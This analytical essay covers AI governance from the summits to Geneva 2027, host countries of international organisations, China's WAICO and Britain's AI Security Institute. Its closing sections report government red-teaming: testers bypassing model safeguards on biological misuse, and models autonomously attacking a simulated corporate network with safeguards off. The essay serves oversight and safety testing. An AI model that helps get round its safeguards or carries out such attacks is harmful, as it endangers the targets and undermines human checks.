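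The promises made in Seoul were due by the Paris summit, but France had little interest in following up on them. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes how participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city. The new edition of Bengio's report was given a back room. Delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh had come hoping to continue the work of Bletchley, and his tone is bitter, but the location of the meetings is a fact and supports his case.

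France also failed to get two of the most important signatures. According to *The Times*, as cited by RUSI, the United States had insisted that the declaration leave out existential risk, environmental effects and the United Nations. Vance told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries that sought burdensome regulation. The United States then refused to sign, which observers attributed partly to language on diversity and inclusion.

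Britain also refused to sign, but it said this was because the text had too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A leaked draft was already vague and contained no firm commitments, so France had little left to concede. Removing more might have pleased the United States, but it would have given Britain another reason not to sign. Several other countries from the Bletchley group also declined, though China signed.

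France was probably only partly responsible for this. Macron's government chose the new subject, but Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks before the summit, and a French summit devoted to safety might have lost American support even sooner. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider says in *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), that the geopolitical situation was already changing before the government changed in Washington. A more careful host could have kept the company frameworks on the main programme, but it probably couldn't have secured an American signature on a safety text.

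### New Delhi, February 2026

Through its AI Impact Summit, India wanted to lead the Global South in AI governance, offer a "third way" between Western and Chinese approaches, and turn attention to health, farming, education and jobs. It won broader support for its declaration than any earlier host. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), reports that 89 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

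The declaration covers fair access to AI, national sovereignty, energy-efficient infrastructure and training. It contains no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards or shared research, and does not mention the UN dialogue on AI that was to open in Geneva five months later. Komaitis thinks this restraint fits the purpose of the summit series, since no earlier summit was set up to produce binding standards. He credits India with putting countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America at the centre of the event, and thinks the emphasis on social uses corrected a narrow focus on existential risk and corporate competition.

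Investment pledges came to more than $250 billion. Like Macron, Narendra Modi could present his summit as a success even though no government had accepted a limit on AI.

In little more than two years, between the 2023 and 2026 summits, the word in the title changed from "safety" to "impact", and the discussion moved from catastrophe to access, growth and development. This change was reasonable because poorer countries have more to gain from a cheap medical model than from a threshold for bioweapons, and more of them attend a meeting about opportunity. But a host that wants 89 governments and organisations to endorse a text on frontier safety would have to accept one with very little substance.

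### Proposals for a more permanent series

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, described the summit series as the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance and said it had become more structured. That description was too favorable, since *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update to the Oxford memo published in July, found that the series still runs on informal arrangements.

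The original memo set out the options for five decisions that the organisers of any summit series have to make. The table compares the memo's recommendations with the situation in 2026.

| Decision | Options | Recommendation in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; turns by region; joint hosts | Regions take turns, countries bid, and members choose two years ahead | Hosts announced up to 2028 |
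| Secretariat | The host's staff; a small team that stays on between summits; an independent permanent body | A small continuing team | Still ad hoc |
| Who attends | The host's guests; members who meet set criteria; a core group plus guests; every country | Two tracks, one for a core group and one open to more countries | Not adopted |
| Agenda | The host; parallel working groups; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | Three successive hosts together | Still led by the host |
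| Frequency | Yearly with continuing contact; a flexible biannual schedule; yearly with meetings in between | Yearly, with technical and ministerial meetings in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva; technical meetings still only a recommendation |

The two-track proposal is the most important, because it is meant to separate the subjects that have competed since Seoul. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI. Its members would qualify through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, experts or regulation. The leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, a much wider group of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Any political declaration would focus on Track 1.

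Velasco and colleagues argue for a smaller track because a small group reaches agreement more easily, and countries with fewer resources already have a voice in universal bodies such as the United Nations. They accept that this track would look exclusive and could create an artificial division within AI governance. Bletchley offers some support for the idea, since Britain ran something like two tracks there by inviting fewer governments to the second day. The safety commitments also came from the two summits with about 28 countries, not from the two large ones. But the American government and the summits' subject changed at about the same time as the guest list, so the size of the meetings may not be the cause.

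Ó hÉigeartaigh would separate extreme risks completely from growth and inclusion. He argued after the Paris summit that it would be a mistake for India to combine them, because the result would be confused and watered down. He wanted dedicated channels for security risks, starting with Britain and the United States, which had the strongest testing institutes. A separate channel would depend less on the next host's preferences, but it would lose the leaders and publicity that put pressure on companies. That is a reason to prefer two tracks within one summit.

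Under the two-track plan, a country that wants to be a hub could bid to host only if it were a Track 1 member, and the memo's list of sixteen potential members does not include Switzerland. Yet the memo also recommends neutral venues because they help bring in the major AI powers. Reserving hosting for countries with advanced AI could exclude some of the countries best placed to offer a neutral venue.

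The plan would also reduce a host's power, because the core group would set the agenda for advanced AI. The host would keep control of Track 2 and have the final word on the summit's results. Governments compete to host partly because they can shape the event to suit themselves, so it isn't surprising that they have been slow to give up that control. In the July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues repeat the case for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

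Hosts now get more advance notice. The Emirates learned in February 2026 that it would host in 2028, and it will co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). That gives two successive hosts a reason to plan together. Switzerland was chosen more informally. In Paris, its minister Albert Rösti expressed interest in hosting, and his department then prepared in close collaboration with India. The final decision was to come at the Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026).

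### Geneva in June 2027

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government is aiming for partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that outlast the event, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (August 2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the work. Preparatory events called Road to Geneva will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications.

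These aims are more modest than the ones Switzerland began with. When President Guy Parmelin announced the summit in New Delhi, he said it would focus on international law and building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers did not control AI governance. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported that by July Rösti, whose department leads the preparations, welcomed international governance provided it was "minimal". The August announcement contains no promise of common rules. The two statements are compatible, since rules can be both common and few, but the emphasis has changed.

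Schneider told SATW that a small country cannot impose solutions, so Switzerland will concentrate on subjects where it sees a chance of the broadest possible consensus. He expects its reputation for fair and inclusive processes to help. This is a sensible way to avoid a repeat of Paris, but it makes a strong text on frontier safety less likely, because governments agree least on that subject. According to La Télé, Rösti said at the UN dialogue in July that Switzerland wanted to connect norm-making more closely with science and practical uses. A host could do that on a narrow technical point without every government's signature.

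### Britain after Bletchley

Britain's experience suggests that hosting one summit is not enough to make a country a hub. A week after Bletchley, the British government declared that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". In Seoul, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, promised that Britain would "continue to play the leading role on the global stage". Less than nine months later, Britain did not sign the declaration at the next summit in the series it had founded.

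Britain has kept some of the administrative work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official record of the Seoul pledge, and British officials added the four new companies to it in February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Co-hosting in Seoul also gave Britain a second chance to pursue its original agenda. After Seoul, its influence over the series dropped sharply. France replaced the summits' subject, and India broadened it further. Switzerland prepared its bid with India and will run its summit with the Emirates.

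In 2023, Michael Frank of CSIS doubted that Britain could move far enough from the United States to act as an independent arbiter, given their shared security policy, research ties and commercial interests. Both countries later refused to sign the Paris declaration. But Britain's stated objection was that the declaration did too little on security and governance, which was not Vance's complaint, so the refusal alone doesn't show that Britain was following the United States. It does show that the country that founded the summits has little control over a declaration when another government drafts it.

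Britain mostly kept the parts of Bletchley that it continued to fund. The AI Safety Institute still had staff and a budget after the summit, and it could test models without the next host's permission. But the institute's work also changed with the politics. When the government renamed it shortly after the Paris summit, it also dropped the work on bias and freedom of expression, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*.

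Britain is now pursuing the Manchester Compact through its G20 presidency. The presidency rotates among members, so Britain would have held it even without hosting the Bletchley summit.

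## What a headquarters gives its host country

A headquarters keeps an organisation's staff and regular meetings in one city for decades, so a government that wants lasting influence over AI rules might reasonably prefer hosting one to hosting a summit or holding a rotating presidency. But a country can host an organisation without having any say in its decisions. The United Nations has had its European headquarters in Geneva since 1946, but Switzerland had no vote in the General Assembly until it joined the UN in 2002. Swiss voters had rejected membership by about three to one in 1986.

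### Jobs, money and influence

Few researchers have tried to measure how a headquarters affects its host's influence, partly because a fair comparison is hard to make. Governments tend to put international organisations in rich, stable countries that were already active in diplomacy, so simply comparing hosts with other countries would overstate the effect of the headquarters. One exception to this pattern is the UN Environment Programme, which the General Assembly placed in Nairobi in 1972 after developing countries used their majority to get a headquarters in the Global South.

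The local economic gains are easier to study. *The impact of public employment* (Becker, Heblich and Sturm, 2021) compares the growth of Bonn, which became the seat of West Germany's government after the Second World War, with that of a control group of German cities. Each additional public job in Bonn destroyed about 0.2 jobs in industry and created just over one elsewhere in the private sector. If the same ratio held for an international secretariat of 300 people, the host city would gain a net total of roughly 250 private jobs. This is only a rough guide, because Bonn received a whole national government, but it suggests a modest gain for a city the size of Shanghai or Geneva.

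Cities publish larger figures. New York's mayoral office estimated in 2016 that the UN and the missions and agencies around it had generated $3.69 billion of economic output and about 25,000 jobs in the city in 2014. Such estimates usually do not account for what the same land and workers would have produced without the organisation.

Hosts also gain staff posts, though mostly junior ones. The UN recruits its clerical and support staff locally, but it recruits professional staff worldwide and tries to balance their nationalities. Similarly, Belgians hold more than a tenth of the European Commission's posts, many of them in support grades, although Belgium has less than 3% of the EU's population. These jobs bring income to the host country, but support staff do not decide the content of legislation.

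Posts with real authority bring benefits to the holder's country. Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, studied the European commissioner for agriculture, who controls the largest single fund in the EU budget. Having a national in the job raised a country's share of the budget by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year, compared with other times. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries received roughly twice as much from the bank's main lending arm while they sat on its board, an average of $60 million more.

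Neither result depends on where the organisation has its offices. The agriculture commissioner works in Brussels whatever their nationality, and Belgium gains nothing from the appointment. Both studies measure money, and it is easier to direct money to one country than to word a safety rule in that country's favour. Still, they suggest that a government seeking influence should care more about who runs an organisation and who votes in it than about where it is based.

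A poor location can weaken the organisation itself. *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance* (Ivanova, 2010) names location, formal design and leadership as reasons for the UN Environment Programme's uneven record. The programme's main job was to coordinate the environmental work of other UN agencies, but it had trouble doing this from its headquarters in Nairobi, Kenya, because nearly all of those agencies were thousands of kilometres away.

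### Vienna and the nuclear inspectors

People who propose an AI watchdog usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind, so its host is the most useful comparison. Governments chose Vienna in 1957 largely because of Austria's position between the two Cold War blocs. Austria had declared permanent neutrality in 1955, after the four occupying powers left, so the United States and the Soviet Union could both send officials there without conceding anything to the other. Austria's lack of nuclear weapons and of any important nuclear industry did not count against it.

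The agency's authority comes from its statute and from treaties, not from its host country. The statute lets it check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but the state has to agree to these checks, known as safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made that agreement compulsory for every member without nuclear weapons. Each of these states makes its own safeguards agreement with the agency, declares its nuclear material and admits inspectors. If the inspectors find a breach, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

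Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency but has little part in running it. It has one vote in the General Conference, sits on the Board only in some years, and pays less than 1% of the regular budget, compared with about a quarter for the United States. None of the agency's six directors general has been Austrian. Two came from Sweden and one each from the United States, Egypt, Japan and Argentina.

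Austria's own nuclear policy gives a better test, because Austria twice wanted something different from what the agency was doing. In 1978 Austrians voted very narrowly against starting up their only nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, and parliament then banned nuclear power. The agency, whose statutory purpose is to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, kept promoting it from Vienna. Later, Austria became a leading sponsor of the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. It held a conference in 2014, collected support for a pledge and then negotiated at the UN in New York. The headquarters seems to have contributed little to this effort, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

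Hosting the agency gave Austria valuable convening power. Other bodies followed the agency to Vienna, including the UN's offices on drugs and crime and on industrial development. The city became a normal place to hold difficult negotiations, and it is useful for them because diplomats and technical experts already live there. Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear agreement in Vienna in 2015, but Austria was not a participant and did not write the terms.

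### California and the internet's names

The host country did have influence over the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), and other governments resented that influence for almost two decades. ICANN coordinates the system of internet names. Its most sensitive task concerns the root zone, the master list that directs computers to each top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. A country whose domain disappeared from the list would lose most of its websites and email addresses.

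ICANN's founders incorporated it in 1998 as a non-profit company in California. It worked under agreements with the US Department of Commerce, which also had to approve each change to the root zone. The United States therefore had leverage through both the contract and its jurisdiction over the company. In practice the department approved changes almost automatically. It intervened more openly in 2005, when it asked ICANN to delay a planned .xxx domain for pornography after American conservative groups complained. Other governments had also objected, but only the United States held the contract. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it in 2011.

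At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, many governments demanded that oversight of ICANN move to an international body. The summit agreed only to create a discussion forum, and ICANN's contract with the US government stayed in place. The pressure increased after Edward Snowden revealed details of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took it over. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after four US states failed to stop the transfer in court. Since then, a community of companies, engineers, governments and internet users has been able to overrule or remove ICANN's board.

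The transfer ended the contract, but ICANN is still a Californian company, subject to American courts and sanctions. In 2016 it fell to a US appeals court to decide whether victims of terrorism could seize the national domains of Iran, Syria and North Korea to satisfy judgments against those governments. The court ruled against the victims. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to block the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, and the board did so two weeks later. Thousands of charities had also opposed the sale, so the attorney general's letter may not have been decisive, but no foreign official could have put ICANN under the same legal pressure.

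The two cases differ mainly in the organisation's legal form. A treaty gives the IAEA immunity from Austrian courts, while ICANN has no such protection in California. Any aspiring hub faces a trade-off, because the more power a host keeps over an organisation, the more reason other states have to distrust the organisation or build a rival. Austria gave up nearly all its power over the IAEA, and few governments have complained that the agency is an Austrian instrument.

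### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China is trying to both found and host an international AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation body at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), and the UN secretary-general attended the signing (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). WAICO will have its permanent headquarters in Shanghai.

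More states joined WAICO within weeks. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

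The absences matter more for safety. Hárs, a Hungarian scholar of international law, notes in the survey *WAICO emerges* (2026) that the United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea and Australia stayed out. India did too, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, signed. Hárs attributes India's absence to its hostility towards Pakistan, a founding member, and to its interest in European models of regulation. Britain and Switzerland are not on SESEC's list either. China is therefore the only member with leading frontier developers, so a strict WAICO rule on training frontier models would, for now, apply almost entirely to Chinese companies.

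The agreement was not public when Hárs wrote, two days after the signing. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has since written the fullest account of it, going through the text article by article.

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to all with a human-centred approach, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it, and to address risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 limits the work to civilian uses and lists WAICO's functions, which include matching members that need AI services with members that supply them, and supporting training, joint research and open-source software. WAICO will also "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This function is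 the most likely to produce rules, and it appears in the same clause as the exchange of best practices.

WAICO has only two organs, a Council of members that takes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and Magliveras found no further detail about the chair's powers. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and admit observers. WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC described it. Given what Gehring and Schneider found in Brussels, outsiders may learn more about Chinese influence from the nationality of the Secretariat's first head than from the Shanghai address.

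### Voting in the Council

Article 7 requires two-thirds of all members to attend before the Council can decide anything. The Council then seeks consensus, and if every effort fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organisation of 29 members, and a single vote in an organisation of three. Both figures hold only if at least one attending member abstains. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so at least 20 members must attend. If all 20 vote, a decision needs two-thirds of them, which is 13.33, so 14 votes. If one abstains, the usual UN rule counts that member as present but not voting. Two-thirds of the remaining 19 is 12.67, so 13 votes are enough. Further abstentions can lower the number again.

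With three members, two must attend. If both vote, both must agree, since one vote out of two is only half. One vote is enough only if the other member abstains. The table applies the same method to the 38 members that China now counts.

| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that number attend and all vote | Votes needed if one of them abstains | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
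|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 26 |

Magliveras's underlying worry still holds after the correction. Fourteen votes are less than half of 29, so a minority of the membership could commit the organisation. With a Council of three, two governments could run an organisation meant to be global.

The rule gives China no special protection as host. At a full meeting of 29 members, it would take ten votes against a proposal to block it, and China has one. In a Council of three, the other two members could outvote China. China has much stronger formal powers at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in 2016. It holds more than a quarter of the votes there, so it can block the most important decisions alone, because they require three-quarters.

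China may still seldom lose, because the Council decides by consensus where it can, and few members would want to defeat the country that founded the organisation and is likely to pay for much of its work. China's influence would come from money, technology and bilateral relations, all of which it would have even if the office were in another country. Kazakhstan has already asked for a share of the hosting. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered Astana for the organisation's first meeting (Bland, 2026, *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting*).

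### Money and ratification

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Magliveras finds the choice of the postal union puzzling. The Council may also consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. The agreement leaves the amounts to later regulations.

Article 9 also allows WAICO to accept contributions from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and to earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on members being willing to refuse money. For example, a Chinese AI company could offer to pay for training on its own models, and a Council made up largely of countries that want training would have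 little reason to object.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no reservations. Russia accepted the agreement on 18 November through a decree signed by its prime minister, which also instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification.

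These were the two known ratifications by early December 2026, so WAICO appeared to need one more to exist legally. Its founders seem to have set the number low so that it could start quickly, but this means it could begin with three members and wait years for the rest. Magliveras thinks the organisation's future would be in doubt if membership did not then rise substantially. Members can also leave on a year's notice.

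The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights has a higher threshold for entering into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Magliveras says it has no ratifications, but the European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member, ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Georgia has signed both agreements, so at least one government evidently considers them compatible.

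### China's case and its critics

China presents WAICO mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He called China's early ratification a sign of sincerity. The ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

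The strongest part of this case is that poorer countries want what China is offering. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" with Southeast Asian countries in AI capacity-building, and that it portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries left behind in the AI race (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Western governments have mostly offered these countries a place in discussions of risk, but a cheap model and someone who can operate it are worth more to a health ministry with no AI engineers.

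The offer is still small for the size of the membership. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the places were split evenly among WAICO's 37 members other than China, each country would receive about 27 a year. Xi also announced regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system.

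Veronika Blablová, writing in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026), thinks WAICO looks mostly like an "institutionalized container" for work that China already does bilaterally. She notes that little is known about its funding, functioning or specific projects. WAICO's articles, as Magliveras describes them, support her view. The clearest duty they place on a member is to pay its contribution. He reports no obligation to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors, obligations that would make WAICO resemble the IAEA.

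Magliveras is more hopeful about WAICO. He argues that the UN's present work on AI cannot lead to binding law, and that WAICO could fill the gap by adopting legally binding principles without a further treaty. The UN would then find it hard to ignore them. However, he does not cite an article that gives the Council this power, and the members' main reason for joining appears to be access to technology. Many of them might leave, or never ratify, if the Council began to impose burdensome duties.

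Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, sees more danger in it. He argues in the CEIAS collection that an institution can shape norms without binding anyone, by training officials, setting standards and building networks. He expects WAICO to make China's approach to AI, which gives the state control of information, seem normal to officials, who would then promote it elsewhere. Hárs found no mention of human rights in the early statements about WAICO, apart from references to safe use.

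Blablová suggests that norms could also spread through the models themselves. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, takes on the developer's choices about what the model will refuse. She adds that a standing group of partners could support Chinese positions at the UN. Thirty-eight states make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, although nothing obliges them to vote together.

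Both predictions are plausible, but neither can be tested yet. Either effect would come mainly from Chinese training and technology, which reached these countries before WAICO existed. To show that the organisation made a difference, a researcher would have to find that members changed their rules or their UN votes more than similar countries that stayed out. The researcher could compare Malaysia and Indonesia, which have joined, with Thailand and the Philippines, which have not.

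WAICO's membership could still be useful for safety. According to Blablová, studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards ("jailbreak") than comparable Western ones. If members that depend on these models used the Council to ask for better testing, the request would go to the one government with authority over the developers. But buyers with few alternatives are in a weak position to insist, and low prices are a large part of why these members choose Chinese models.

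WAICO's relationship with the UN is also ambiguous. China says that WAICO will support the UN's work, and Article 3 commits the organisation to convergence with it. But China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. António Guterres attended the signing, but Hárs observed that he did not explicitly endorse the organisation.

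### South Korea's Global AI Hub

South Korea wants to attract existing organisations rather than found one. Its planned Global AI Hub involves nine international organisations and five development banks. These partners work mostly on matters such as health, labour, food and infrastructure, so the hub's natural subject is how poorer countries can use AI, with safety at best a secondary concern.

This plan is easier to carry out than China's because it doesn't require a new treaty. An agency can open an office or run a joint programme under its existing mandate. For the same reason, South Korea would gain no new authority over AI. A UN agency's office in Korea would take instructions from the agency's headquarters, which takes its own from the member states.

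In 2012 South Korea won the seat of the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. The fund has operated from the Songdo district of Incheon since 2013. A 24-member board, split equally between developed and developing countries, decides which projects to finance. The fund's executive directors have come from Tunisia, Australia, France and Portugal. Songdo has gained staff, visitors and a reputation in climate finance, but the main decisions depend on the board and the countries that supply the money.

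The hub might help with safety indirectly, because officials from many countries would work there on the practical problems of using AI, including failures, and their reports could help testers. But a development agency needs governments' continued cooperation and a bank needs borrowers, so neither has much reason to confront a country over an unsafe system. South Korea's AI law, which imposes duties on developers, is likely to give it more control over frontier companies than the hub will.

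### The UN dialogue in Geneva and New York

Geneva's latest gain is even less permanent. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. As Magliveras points out, the dialogue cannot produce binding law. Under the resolution, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the discussion is summarized at the end. None of this gives Switzerland a special role.

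The first session showed that the choice of venue does little to resolve disagreement between the major powers. According to TNW, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality.

Switzerland benefits from having the delegations come to Geneva. Its officials meet people they will need for their own summit in June 2027, and because so many UN agencies are there, poorer countries with a mission in the city can attend cheaply. But the General Assembly decides where the dialogue meets, and it has assigned the next session, in May 2027, to New York.

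New York is the less neutral venue. Delegates without a US visa cannot attend in person, and the American government has refused visas before, despite its obligations as the UN's host. In 1988 it denied one to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who planned to address the General Assembly. The other members moved the debate to Geneva, where he spoke that December.

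## Testing and scientific authority

A country can gain influence over AI rules by knowing more than others about AI models. Its scientists can test a model and publish their findings and methods. The United States can't stop another government from publishing such results, though it can refuse a visa to a delegate. Governments without their own testing laboratory can use the work to write rules or warn their industries, and companies can use it to fix their products. Nobody has to act on the results, but many governments need them. The United Nations scientific panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

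### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain started first, with Sunak's taskforce. The institute that grew out of it is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. By 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff, including senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and announced a new team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. The institute continued its work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

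Anyone can test a public chatbot by subscribing to it, but the public version refuses many dangerous requests. A tester who asks it for help with a cyberattack learns how well the refusals work and little about what the model could do without them. Measuring that requires a version with the safeguards off, preferably before release, while the developer can still change the product. Only the developer can supply that version, and the institute relies on voluntary arrangements with each company.

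Those arrangements took time to work. In April 2024, ten months after Sunak announced that three companies would give Britain early access, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test anything before release. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

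Companies have their own reasons to cooperate with the institute. It can call on government specialists in weapons and intelligence whom companies could not hire, and companies can cite its work to customers and legislators as evidence that they take care over safety.

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute published its most striking result so far on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack without human help. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders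 had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but they left none in Zero Energy.

The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

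The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

OpenAI rates its own models for risk, and "Critical" is the top tier. One criterion for that tier in cybersecurity is whether a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. Zero Energy measures a very similar ability, and the institute concluded that the results support a Critical rating for both Astra models.

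OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating on 17 November, two weeks before the institute published, so the institute was confirming a developer's judgement. The confirmation is still useful, because outsiders have reason to distrust a company's account of its own product. The company may want to hide a danger or advertise a strength. But it would be much better evidence of influence if a developer had raised its rating because the institute disagreed.

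The test may also have influenced the product. The institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access, as the company told *The Guardian*. The test may not have caused these changes, since OpenAI considered the model Critical and had reason to make them anyway.

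Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. The network had automated controls but no security team watching it, so the runs can't show whether a model would escape detection in a real company. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search through. These are serious limits on any claim about real attacks, but they matter less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

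### What the institute's findings have changed

The institute's work on safeguards, in which its staff try to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, is better evidence that it changes what companies do. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that testers from the British and American institutes had found a weakness so serious that the company restructured part of its safeguards. OpenAI reported that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. Both companies have an interest in looking responsive, but they describe specific repairs to their products, and no summit declaration can be credited with any.

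The *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still found a way around the safeguards in every system they tested. Companies were also investing in safeguards for their own reasons, so the institute can take credit for only part of the improvement.

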